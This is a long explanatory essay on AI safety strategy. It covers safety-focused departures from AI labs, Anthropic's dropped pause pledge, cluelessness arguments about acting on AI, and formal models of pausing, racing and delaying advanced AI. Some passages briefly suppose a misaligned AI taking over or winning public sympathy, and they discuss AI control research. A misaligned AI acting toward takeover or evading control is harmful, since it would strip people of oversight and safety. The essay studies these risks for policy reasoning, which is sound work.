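Several safety-focused employees left OpenAI in the spring of 2024, including Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo. Leike, a leader of the company's team for controlling future superintelligent systems, wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. Kokotajlo declined to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected this to cost him most of his wealth, and his willingness to lose that much made his warnings more credible.

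The departures helped to expose how OpenAI kept former employees quiet. Until May 2024, it used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which also barred them from acknowledging that they had signed. A public outcry then made OpenAI stop, as 80,000 Hours recounts. This probably made later warnings from insiders more likely, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI built AI more slowly or more safely.

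Resignations have continued. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and published a letter warning that the world was in peril. Two weeks later the company loosened its main safety policy, so any influence the letter had was not enough to prevent the change.

Someone can also leave a company without leaving the field. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left at about the same time and helped found Safe Superintelligence. Both moved their effort to places they trusted more, so the calculation about lost progress barely applies to them. But OpenAI lost people who might have objected to its later decisions. 80,000 Hours thinks that internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignations will often make no difference and could backfire, though an employee who takes safety seriously may still influence colleagues.

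### The case for building at the frontier

Some people who fear AI conclude that careful people should build it. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, partly because they worried about leaving advanced AI to Google. In 2021 Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they wanted a company more focused on safety.

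80,000 Hours gives the argument for a safety-focused company that builds frontier AI. It can do safety research on the most capable models, test them for dangers and warn others credibly, and use early AI systems to defend against later ones. It can also set an example that rivals follow and lobby for better laws. All of this works better from the frontier, so the company has to keep building powerful AI. Slowing down now might even be dangerous if computing power keeps growing in the meantime and the last steps come very quickly.

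Replaceability is a weak excuse for a founder. If an applicant turns down a job at an existing company, somebody else may take it, but a company that nobody founds has no jobs to fill. OpenAI and Anthropic each added a competitor, with its own investors, staff and customers. Any new group can also reason that it would be the most responsible, though at most one can be right. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, Anthropic's distrusted OpenAI, and Sutskever then left OpenAI to start another company.

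Suppose five companies are equally likely to build the first dangerous AI, and each would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe with it. A sixth company, just as likely to get there first, would have only a 10% chance of causing one. If it joins, the overall risk falls from 20% to 18.3%. But if the extra competition makes every company hurry and raises each one's risk by a tenth, the overall risk is 20.2%, slightly higher than without the sixth company. These numbers are invented, but in some models of technology races an extra competitor does make everyone less careful.

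Anthropic's record is mixed. Its September 2023 safety policy was the first of its kind, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies. But Anthropic was also the first leading AI company to put its models on classified military networks, which a company wholly devoted to slowing AI development would probably not have done.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

That policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, tied safeguards to a model's capabilities. If a model became able to help make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to add stronger protections against misuse and theft. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards aren't ready.

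Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the pledge had never been fully unconditional. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second also allowed this whenever a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did less, whereas it now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

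Anthropic (2026) explains that it had hoped the thresholds would persuade governments and other companies to act together when a model reached one, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had. Its models did well enough on quick tests of biological knowledge that it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer studies ended. Meanwhile, the US government had come to favour competitiveness over safety. Some of the later safeguards may also be impossible for one company alone. The research organisation RAND considers the strictest protection against theft "currently not possible".

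The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that it had reached a threshold, since the admission could force it to stop. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily think the company was making a commitment it couldn't later abandon. Many outsiders did think so, and Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless.

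That is too strong, because Anthropic kept the protections it already had and agreed to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The policy had also helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union that require companies to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic kept the measures it had found manageable and dropped the promise that could have made it fall behind the frontier. It dropped that promise before reaching the higher levels, so nobody can know whether it would have honoured it. It still paused some training later in 2026, though the new policy no longer implied that it would.

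Anthropic defends the change with a version of the replaceability argument. It says that if it stopped while others continued, less responsible companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is more plausible for a company than for an individual, because rivals with similar products can quickly take over its customers. But a leading company accounts for far more than one ten-thousandth of the field, and governments could have taken a pause seriously as a warning. Williams and Freund give that as a reason to regret the lost pledge, although on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They add that if no company can stop alone without falling behind, Anthropic should push harder for rules that bind them all.

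## Holding back because the effects cannot be foreseen

Anthropic's founders wanted to make AI safer, but they also added a competitor to the race, and nobody knows which effect will matter more in the long run. Someone might look at cases like this and decide that they have no good reason to do anything about AI. The argument runs as follows:

1. Almost all of the difference that an action on AI makes to the value of the world comes from its long-run effects.
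2. Nobody can say whether those effects are good or bad on balance, even in expectation.
3. Longtermist reasons favour an action only if its expected effects are better than those of the alternatives.
4. So longtermist reasons give nobody a ground for acting on AI.

Longtermists can hardly reject the first premise, since they care about AI mainly because its effects may last. Most of the dispute is about the second premise, which requires more than ordinary uncertainty. A doctor who knows that a drug cures 70% of patients and harms 5% can't tell how it will affect the next patient, but still has good reason to prescribe it. Someone who is clueless doesn't have such probabilities to go on.

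### Simple and complex cluelessness

Trivial actions can have enormous effects. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays the helper by a few seconds, which delays other people, and some couple then conceives a different child than they otherwise would have. Everything that child does is partly a result of the good deed. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, retells a priest's story that his predecessor at Passau cathedral had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

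Unforeseeable effects don't actually cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent side effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, their total will on average be about 80 away from zero. But Greaves argues that they cancel in expectation, because for every story in which helping an old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. She calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. An AI researcher faces it, for example, when deciding whether to answer an email before or after lunch.

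The philosopher James Lenman rejects this kind of reasoning, because it assumes that possibilities deserve equal probability whenever no evidence favours one over another. That principle can give contradictory results. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, you could give red a probability of one half (red or not red) or one tenth (one of ten colours). Greaves replies that the principle should be restricted rather than abandoned, since medical statistics depends on something like it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

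Complex cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons to expect one option to have much better long-run effects than another, specific reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. An example is research on AI control, which looks for ways to stop AI systems from doing damage even if they have the wrong goals. It might prevent an AI takeover, but it might also make companies complacent, so that they deploy systems they would otherwise have considered too dangerous. These two possibilities aren't symmetrical, so nobody can assume that they cancel out.

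### Expected values that cover a range

Many philosophers think that someone in this position should use all the probabilities that the evidence allows, called imprecise probabilities, rather than settle on one. Suppose a safety project is worth +10 if it helps and −10 if it backfires, doing nothing is worth 0, and the evidence allows any probability of helping from 25% to 90%. The project's expected value then ranges from −5 to +8, so it is better than doing nothing on some reasonable probabilities and worse on others.

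That doesn't make the two options equally good. If they were equal, adding a sure benefit of 1 to the project would make it better than doing nothing. But its expected value would then range from −4 to +9, so the comparison would still be unclear. The project with the extra benefit is still better than the project without it, even though their ranges overlap, because its expected value is higher by 1 whichever probability is used.

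Greaves considers three rules for choosing in such cases.

| Rule | Verdict in the example |
|---|---|
| An option is permissible unless some alternative is better on every reasonable probability | Both options are permissible |
| An option is permissible only if no alternative is better on any reasonable probability | Neither option is permissible |
| An option is definitely permissible or impermissible only where the probabilities agree | It is indeterminate which option is permissible |

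She tentatively prefers the last rule because it best explains why these decisions feel so uncomfortable. People choosing between two equally good options just pick one and don't feel that they are missing something.

Mogensen applies the first rule, usually called the maximality rule, to two charities. One grants wishes to seriously ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500. The other distributes malaria nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that $757 to $3,197 spent this way does as much good as saving a young child's life. But nets also affect population, economic growth and innovation, which in turn affect the risk of human extinction. Changing that risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could outweigh all the direct benefits. Mogensen thinks the wish charity is expected to do more good under some reasonable probabilities, so under the rule someone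 who wants only to do the most good may give to either.

Mogensen doubts that work on AI risk escapes this problem, even though it aims at the far future directly. Nobody can observe the results over thousands of years, so supporters rely on intuitive guesses, which have a poor record in areas where people can check them. He admits that he can't prove that the range of reasonable probabilities is so wide. He is even inclined to believe that effective altruists' usual priorities are correct, although he knows of no decision theory that supports them without understating people's uncertainty.

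### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that we should expect a wide range because some possible futures have never occurred to anyone and the possibilities people do consider are very rough. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers both a world in which the AI keeps everything and one in which it leaves humans 1% of the reachable universe.

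DiGiovanni argues that nobody can safely extrapolate from known possibilities to unknown ones. People who like to act may think of more reasons for acting, and the possibilities anyone thinks of depend on the conversations and books they happen to come across. Suppose someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds realises that the campaign could help a hostile AI win public sympathy and take over. They should probably become more pessimistic about the effects they haven't thought of, but there is no obvious way to work out how much.

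He thinks a project must have a goal worth achieving and must achieve it without doing greater damage elsewhere. The second requirement is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose a project moves 1 percentage point of probability from an AI takeover to rule by benevolent humans, and 0.1 of a point from a takeover to rule by malevolent humans. Suppose also that a takeover is worth 0 and benevolent rule is worth +100. If malevolent rule is worth −500, the project gains 1 and loses 0.5, so it does good on balance. If malevolent rule is worth −1,500, the project gains 1 and loses 1.5, so it does harm on balance, even though it has the intended effect in ten of the eleven cases where it changes the outcome.

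DiGiovanni's own example is AI control. He supposes that working on it could do anything from lowering the chance of a permanent AI takeover by 2 percentage points to raising it by 1. He says that he made these numbers up, and that a narrower range would be even more arbitrary. But because he chose a range that extends on both sides of zero, it only illustrates his conclusion and isn't evidence for it. By contrast, Greaves and MacAskill, whom he quotes, don't think any reasonable probabilities imply that work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks this greatly understates how such work could backfire.

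In *Cluelessness*, a later summary, DiGiovanni (2026) draws the much broader conclusion that impartial concern for all consequences doesn't justify preferring any action to any other.

### Whether doing nothing is a neutral default

Declining to act on AI also has effects that nobody can foresee. An engineer who stays out of AI safety might otherwise have found a serious flaw in a widely used system, or invented a technique that made dangerous systems more profitable. Setting the value of doing nothing at 0 is just a convenience, since only the difference between the options matters.

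Defenders of cluelessness can accept all this, because they don't argue that inaction is better. Some critics go further and say that people must be able to compare the options because they have to choose one. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose doesn't show that there are impartial reasons for either choice.

Greaves notes that many people drawn to effective altruism give little to charity, although they don't believe that keeping the money has better consequences. They want more confidence that giving will do good before they make such a sacrifice. That is understandable, but it makes personal sacrifice the deciding factor, which sometimes favours action over abstention. Someone with a well-paid job at an AI company, for example, would have to make a sacrifice to abstain.

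People can also treat inaction as the default because they think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. This moral principle doesn't follow from being unable to foresee effects, so they would need to defend it separately.

### Waiting and learning

A more promising reply is that some actions are good under every reasonable probability because they gather information or keep options open. Suppose a study could reveal in advance whether the safety project will help. Someone who waits for the study will carry out the project only if it helps, so waiting has an expected value between 2.5 and 9, minus any value lost by doing the study. If that loss is less than 1, waiting is better than both doing nothing and starting immediately, whichever probability is correct.

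This works so well because the study is perfectly reliable and has no side effects. DiGiovanni argues that cluelessness also applies to saving resources for better-informed successors. Research on AI risk could publicise a dangerous idea or take time from a more urgent project. Meanwhile, other people keep building AI, so the options that a cautious person hoped to keep may disappear.

These worries count more against large, public efforts than against a private decision to spend a month reading before choosing a career. The month of reading also has unpredictable side effects, but most of them look like cases of simple cluelessness. To show that the cluelessness is complex, the defender would need a specific reason to expect better-informed people to make the future worse. Even then, the month of reading would support postponing a decision about AI, not abstaining for good.

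### Going with a best guess

Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, discusses the simplest reply, which is to estimate the total value of each option and choose the highest. Greaves thinks this may be right, while Mogensen calls it naive. Lewis favours precise estimates because he thinks people who use them make better decisions. He also points out that forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, and expects similar guesses about which actions do good to be better than nothing.

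DiGiovanni replies that calling these decisions "better" already assumes a precise way of averaging over cases. He also thinks success in forecasting elections and wars is weak evidence that people can forecast a civilisation run by superintelligent machines. Both replies are somewhat persuasive, though the second doesn't show that the guesses are worthless.

MacAskill and the AI researcher Nate Soares suggest that unknown effects should cancel out because nobody knows which way they point. DiGiovanni objects that each newly discovered effect is evidence about the ones still undiscovered. A commenter, Robi Rahman, responds that people should adjust their estimates in the direction of that evidence. DiGiovanni answers that the evidence points in several directions and that it's unclear what the overall adjustment should be.

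Imprecise probabilities also have awkward consequences. The philosopher Adam Elga describes someone who is offered two bets. Suppose their probability of rain tomorrow ranges from 10% to 80%. The first bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and the second does the reverse. Together they guarantee a profit of $5. But the first has an expected value between −$5 and +$12.50 and the second between −$7.50 and +$10, so the maximality rule allows the person to turn down each bet and miss the guaranteed $5. Defenders can reply that a series of choices may be irrational even if each choice is permissible on its own.

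*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* raises a different objection to the rule. There is no sharp boundary between reasonable and unreasonable probabilities, but under the rule, the most extreme ones can be enough to block a requirement to act. The safety project breaks even at a 50% chance of helping. If the reasonable range starts at 51%, the rule requires the project, and if it starts at 49%, the rule permits doing nothing. No evidence about AI is good enough to tell those two ranges apart. DiGiovanni can reply that this matters only in close cases, and that the far future isn't one of them. But he needs an argument that the range extends well below the break-even point, and his invented figures don't provide one.

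Greaves points out that everyday decisions, such as choosing a degree or whether to have children, also involve strong reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, yet most people still manage to choose. DiGiovanni thinks people can trust their judgement in these cases because they understand the situation well and have seen similar choices succeed. By that standard, cluelessness comes in degrees. Predicting how a company will respond to a safety test is much more like an everyday decision than predicting what its AI will do to other galaxies.

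### What remains to guide the choice

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't support abstention, because abstaining is one of the options that nobody can rank. It doesn't support indifference in the strict sense either, since being unable to rank the options is different from judging them equally good. People would have to decide about AI on other grounds. DiGiovanni mentions honesty and compassion, and an engineer could still refuse to build AI to avoid complicity.

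Turning to nearer goals needs a further argument, because someone who cares equally about everyone can't ignore future people just because it is hard to foresee how to help them. Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé proposed such an argument in 2025, called bracketing, and *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) explains it. In one version, a donor sets aside everyone for whom it is indeterminate which option is better, and adds up the effects on everyone else. A donor deciding whether to fund malaria nets would still count a child who would sleep under one, but probably not people born in a thousand years. DiGiovanni has doubts about this general approach, because the answer can depend on how the donor divides up the effects, and no way of dividing them is obviously correct.

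Nearer goals can include preventing an AI catastrophe. If such a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today, reducing its probability by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation, without counting anyone born later. That figure doesn't depend on whether an AI civilisation would be better than a human one in a million years. People who work on AI risk for this reason still need to know whether their work makes a catastrophe more or less likely. That depends largely on how companies, governments and AI systems behave over the next few years, which people can observe and learn from.

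## Delaying or prohibiting advanced AI

A single engineer or company that stops working on AI usually changes little, because others carry on. Most people who want to hold the technology back therefore ask for collective restraint, which can mean a slowdown, a conditional pause or a permanent ban. A slowdown lets the work continue at a lower speed, for example by limiting how many chips developers can buy. A conditional pause stops certain work, such as training the largest models, until developers can show that it is safe to resume.

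The line between delaying and prohibiting advanced AI is blurry. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban under a treaty with no end date. Yet, as Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Conversely, a pause becomes a ban if nobody can ever meet the condition for lifting it.

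### What a delay has to achieve

A longtermist can judge a delay by whether it improves humanity's chance of getting through the arrival of advanced AI. Let p be the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe if it arrives on schedule, and g the amount by which the delay reduces that probability. Let r be the yearly risk of existential catastrophe from other sources, and d the length of the delay in years. The delay helps if

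(1 − r)^d × (1 − p + g) > 1 − p.

The right-hand side is the chance of avoiding catastrophe without the delay. The left-hand side is the chance of avoiding it with the delay, when humanity must get through d more years of other dangers and then faces a smaller risk from AI. If p is 10%, r is 0.1% and d is 5, then g must exceed about 0.45 percentage points, so the delay must reduce the risk from AI from 10% to below about 9.55%. The required reduction is larger for longer delays.

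| Length of delay | Reduction in AI risk needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.09 |
| 5 years | 0.45 |
| 20 years | 1.8 |
| 50 years | 4.6 |
| 100 years | 9.5 |

With these figures, a delay of more than about 105 years can't be worthwhile, because even eliminating the risk from AI wouldn't make up for the other dangers humanity would face in that time. For short delays, the required reduction in AI risk is roughly (1 − p) × r × d. This is smaller if AI is more dangerous, because humanity then has a lower chance of survival to lose by waiting. If p is 50%, a five-year delay needs to reduce AI risk by only 0.25 percentage points.

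The value of r used here is fairly high, at about 9.5% a century. That is nearly a thousand times Ord's estimate of the natural risk, so most of it would have to come from things like nuclear war and engineered pandemics. It may also overstate the risk of waiting, because r should include only the risks that AI would remove. If the danger of nuclear war is the same with or without advanced AI, a five-year delay does not add to it. However, a pause also prolongs exposure to the dangers of existing AI systems if better ones would have helped to control them.

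The condition can also show when to stop waiting. Suppose safety research reduces the remaining risk from AI by 5% of its value each year. Another year's wait is worthwhile as long as that reduction is larger than r × (1 − p). If the risk starts at 10%, waiting remains worthwhile for about 32 years, until the risk is about 1.9%. After that, each further year adds more risk from other dangers than it removes from AI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) examines the same trade-off. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

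A five-year delay that makes AI even slightly safer will therefore usually pass the longtermist test. But a delay can also make AI less safe, and most of the serious objections to a delay are reasons to think it would.

### If lives lost during the delay count for more

The longtermist condition gives almost no weight to the people who die during a delay. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 310 million in five years, and a superintelligence might have saved many of them. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) separate two goals that people may have for AI: that life from Earth eventually reaches its full potential, and that this happens soon enough to benefit people alive now. A delay does little harm to the first goal but can defeat the second.

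Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only people who already exist. He assumes that they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, everyone might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a chance x of immediately killing everyone, it increases life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or x is below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to a third.

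A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. If r is 2.5% instead of 0.1%, a five-year delay has to reduce the risk from AI by about 12 percentage points, which is impossible if the risk without the delay is only 10%.

Bostrom also gives a formula for the best delay. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate afterwards, p₀ the initial risk from AI and k the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, the best launch time is

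t = (1/k) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if this is negative. The table compares his answer with the longtermist one, keeping r at 0.1%.

| Initial risk from AI | Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Best delay for humanity's survival | Best delay for people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 32 years | None |
| 10% | 20% | 14 years | 5 weeks |
| 50% | 5% | 64 years | 9 years |
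| 50% | 20% | 21 years | 7 years |

Two people can agree about how dangerous AI is and how fast safety research is progressing, and still disagree by decades about when to build it. The best launch date also varies among people alive today. Someone who is old or seriously ill has more reason to hurry than a healthy young person, and Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, and the more someone dislikes such gambles, the later their best launch date.

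The 97% figure depends on a way of counting deaths that many people would reject. Bostrom says the probability in his model could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. By the same arithmetic, a plan certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would count as an improvement, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic objected that ordinary people also care about their children's happiness and don't want the world to end. The reply was that concern for existing people may be one part of a more complex ethical view, and so is worth studying separately.

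Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. This fairly describes what Bostrom recommends before AGI, but he also favours a pause once developers have it. Researchers could then study the real system, and he expects their progress to be very rapid for weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and slower after that. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

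Longtermists can agree with him about when a pause is most useful without accepting his reasons for hurrying towards that stage. He planned a second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, but he says in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he set it aside and might never do it.

### Why developers hurry

Restraint is hard to arrange even when it would make everyone safer. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

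A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are competing and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose safety level s, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. Because it already wins half the time, the change also adds ε/2 to its risk. The benefit equals the added risk when s = μ/(2e), so neither team wants to change from that level. If μ/(2e) is above 1, both teams choose complete safety.

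The researchers also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams, enmity and maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
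| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The danger falls when capability matters more than cutting corners, and when the teams are less hostile to each other. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities can increase the danger, because a team has more reason to take risks if it knows that it is behind or that a rival is close. Extra competitors usually increase the danger too, though they can reduce it if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability.

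An agreement would help both teams, but each would be tempted to break it. Suppose there are two teams, e = 1, μ = 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Without an agreement, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5 and has an expected payoff of 0.25. If both promise complete safety and keep that promise, each gets 0.5. But if one secretly lowers its safety to about 0.82, its own payoff rises to 0.54 and the honest team's falls to 0.33. An agreement therefore needs some way to catch cheating or make it unprofitable.

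The model leaves a lot out. It assumes that each team chooses its safety level once, that precautions always slow a team down, and that nobody can stop the race halfway. It shows how competition can produce danger that no team wants, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a real disaster is.

### When everyone means well

Some of the problem would remain even without the rivalry. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take a step that affects the others. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is good for the group. Suppose ten companies could release a system that would do great harm, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is about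 a 40% chance that at least one releases it.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the first company to release a dangerous system is likely to be one that badly underestimated the danger. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from taking such steps alone.

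*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that acting alone has usually turned out well, and notes that the principle's inventors concede that the historical record doesn't support it. This is a good reason to reject the principle as a general rule for science or politics. It is a weaker reason to reject it for actions that could end human history, because in the past people could recover when acting alone went wrong.

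But a rule that requires everyone's consent has the opposite fault. If ten governments must agree before a pause can end, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them prolongs the pause needlessly.

### Whether AI is really an arms race

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that people worried about AI had spent a decade and a half trying to design a safe superintelligence but dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. She tentatively thought some efforts to slow it were worthwhile, and mainly wanted people to consider them.

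Grace argues that people too readily assume AI is an arms race, in which each side does best by building it regardless of what the other side does. In one example, a side loses 1 unit by building AI, and there is a 50% chance that the AI destroys everything, in which case each side loses 10 units. If the world survives and only one side has built AI, that side takes 10 units from the other. These are the average results for one side.

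| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| It builds | −6 | −1 |
| It holds back | −10 | 0 |

Here each side should do what it expects the other to do. If each believes the other will hold back, neither has any reason to build.

This depends on the danger being high. With Grace's payoffs, building is the best choice whatever the rival does if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and holding back is the best choice whatever the rival does if it is above 90%. Someone who puts the chance at 10% is therefore still in an arms race. But Grace made up the payoffs, and in them extinction is no worse than losing everything to a rival. If extinction is ten times worse than that, a side whose rival holds back should also hold back whenever the chance of destruction is above about 8%. Convincing governments of how bad a catastrophe would be could then matter as much as convincing them that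 it is likely.

Grace also built a model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety. In one version, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival spends all its effort on speed and is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. Yet the more careful side does best by putting all its effort into safety and giving up any chance of winning, because the rival gets half the benefit of that safety work. Other reasonable inputs give different answers, so the example mainly shows that the case for racing isn't obvious.

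Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a related case to governments that care only about their own interests. People who favour racing usually picture a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. In this game, if only one country races, it gets a payoff of 4 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

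Supporters of racing can accept that mutual restraint is better than a race, but still think a country does best by racing while its rivals hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum disagree, because they think racing increases the chance of a misaligned AI taking over and gives rivals a reason to attack before they lose. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. They accept that racing may make sense for a country whose rival is certain to race, but think that no rival is certain to, and that cooperation and deterrence can affect what rivals do.

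A slowdown may not need a formal treaty. Grace points out that almost nobody eats sand, even though it is legal, because it is obviously a bad idea. If leaders came to believe that building a certain kind of AI would probably kill them, many would avoid it for the same reason. Stigma and similar laws in separate countries have also held back technologies such as human genetic modification. But the comparison works only if people know which systems are deadly, and it is weaker when building AI is profitable for years before anything goes wrong.

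She also argues that even a short delay could be valuable. In a year, the world has about eight billion person-years to prepare, governments can change, relations between rivals can improve, and public opinion can shift quickly, as it did at the start of the covid pandemic. In the delay condition, all of these can increase g, including by making a further delay possible.

### Less careful rivals

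The most common objection to a slowdown is that the most careful developers would obey and the others would overtake them. Suppose careful developers have a 70% chance of building the first dangerous AI and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if they do, while careless ones have a 20% chance of causing one if they build it first. The total risk is 13%. If only the careful developers pause, they might cut their own risk to 8%, but the total rises to 15.2% if the careless ones' chance of building it first grows to 60%. This delay makes g negative, so it fails the longtermist test even if r is zero. If everyone pauses and both groups' risks fall by a fifth, the total falls to 10.4%.

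The case for a pause depends heavily on who takes part. Bostrom finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer uses its own lead to slow down, because this requires no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But leads in AI last only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but he warns that an exemption for national security might push the work into the military, where there is less public oversight. An international agreement could cover more developers, but some countries might cheat or accuse others of cheating. He suggests that the United States and China could at least suspend large training runs for a fixed period, while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

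*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes that a country can gain security by dropping safety rules to stay ahead. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that gives up its safeguards may soon lose its lead too. This is a strong argument against careless racing. It doesn't support a pause by one country, which could lose its lead just as quickly, and is a better argument for restraint by both countries.

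The effort could also fail because the rules are badly designed. Grace isn't much worried about regulators who don't understand AI, because she thinks almost any clumsy regulation would slow AI development. That may be true, but a slowdown is only useful if it makes AI safer. Rules that delay safety research as much as everything else would give the world more time but make it harder to use that time well. Bostrom fears that companies would spend their effort on paperwork while the real dangers remained.

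### Unused hardware and the right moment to pause

If a pause stops the training of large models but chips and algorithms keep improving, developers will be able to make a sudden leap when the pause ends. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the same budget would buy almost six times as much computing power after a five-year pause. Society would have had no chance to get used to the systems in between. In the worst case, people could eventually build dangerous AI on ordinary computers, and no government could control it.

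This objection applies mainly to pausing only the largest training runs. A pause could also cover the production of advanced chips, which Grace lists among the possible ways to slow AI. When the pause ends, governments could raise the limit on training gradually. Improvements in algorithms are harder to stop because researchers can make some of them with little equipment. The objection is a good reason to keep a pause fairly short or to make it broad enough to cover hardware, but it doesn't show that every pause is harmful.

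A related objection is that safety researchers learn most from advanced systems, so an early pause is worth less than a later one. Bostrom adds that people who sat through a pointless early pause may refuse a later one they need. Grace thinks such arguments could go either way and knows of no decisive analysis.

A late pause depends on somebody recognising when it should begin. Anthropic's original promise to pause depended on whether its models had specific capabilities, which the company often couldn't determine. If developers are likely to miss the right moment, pausing somewhat too early is safer than planning to pause exactly on time. An early pause also gives governments time to practise the inspections that a later agreement would need.

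### A future without AI

Some longtermists fear that a pause would never end. They argue this would be a catastrophe because humanity probably needs advanced AI to settle other stars, end scarcity and protect itself against every natural danger. Without it, people might live much as they do today for another 100,000 years, until a supervolcano or an asteroid killed them. If that future has only a tiny fraction of the value of the best one, never building advanced AI would be almost as bad as extinction.

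This stagnation argument has most force against a permanent ban, and it affects a pause only through the chance that the pause becomes permanent. Call that chance q, and count permanent stagnation as worth nothing. The condition for a worthwhile delay is then

(1 − q) × (1 − r)^d × (1 − p + g) > 1 − p.

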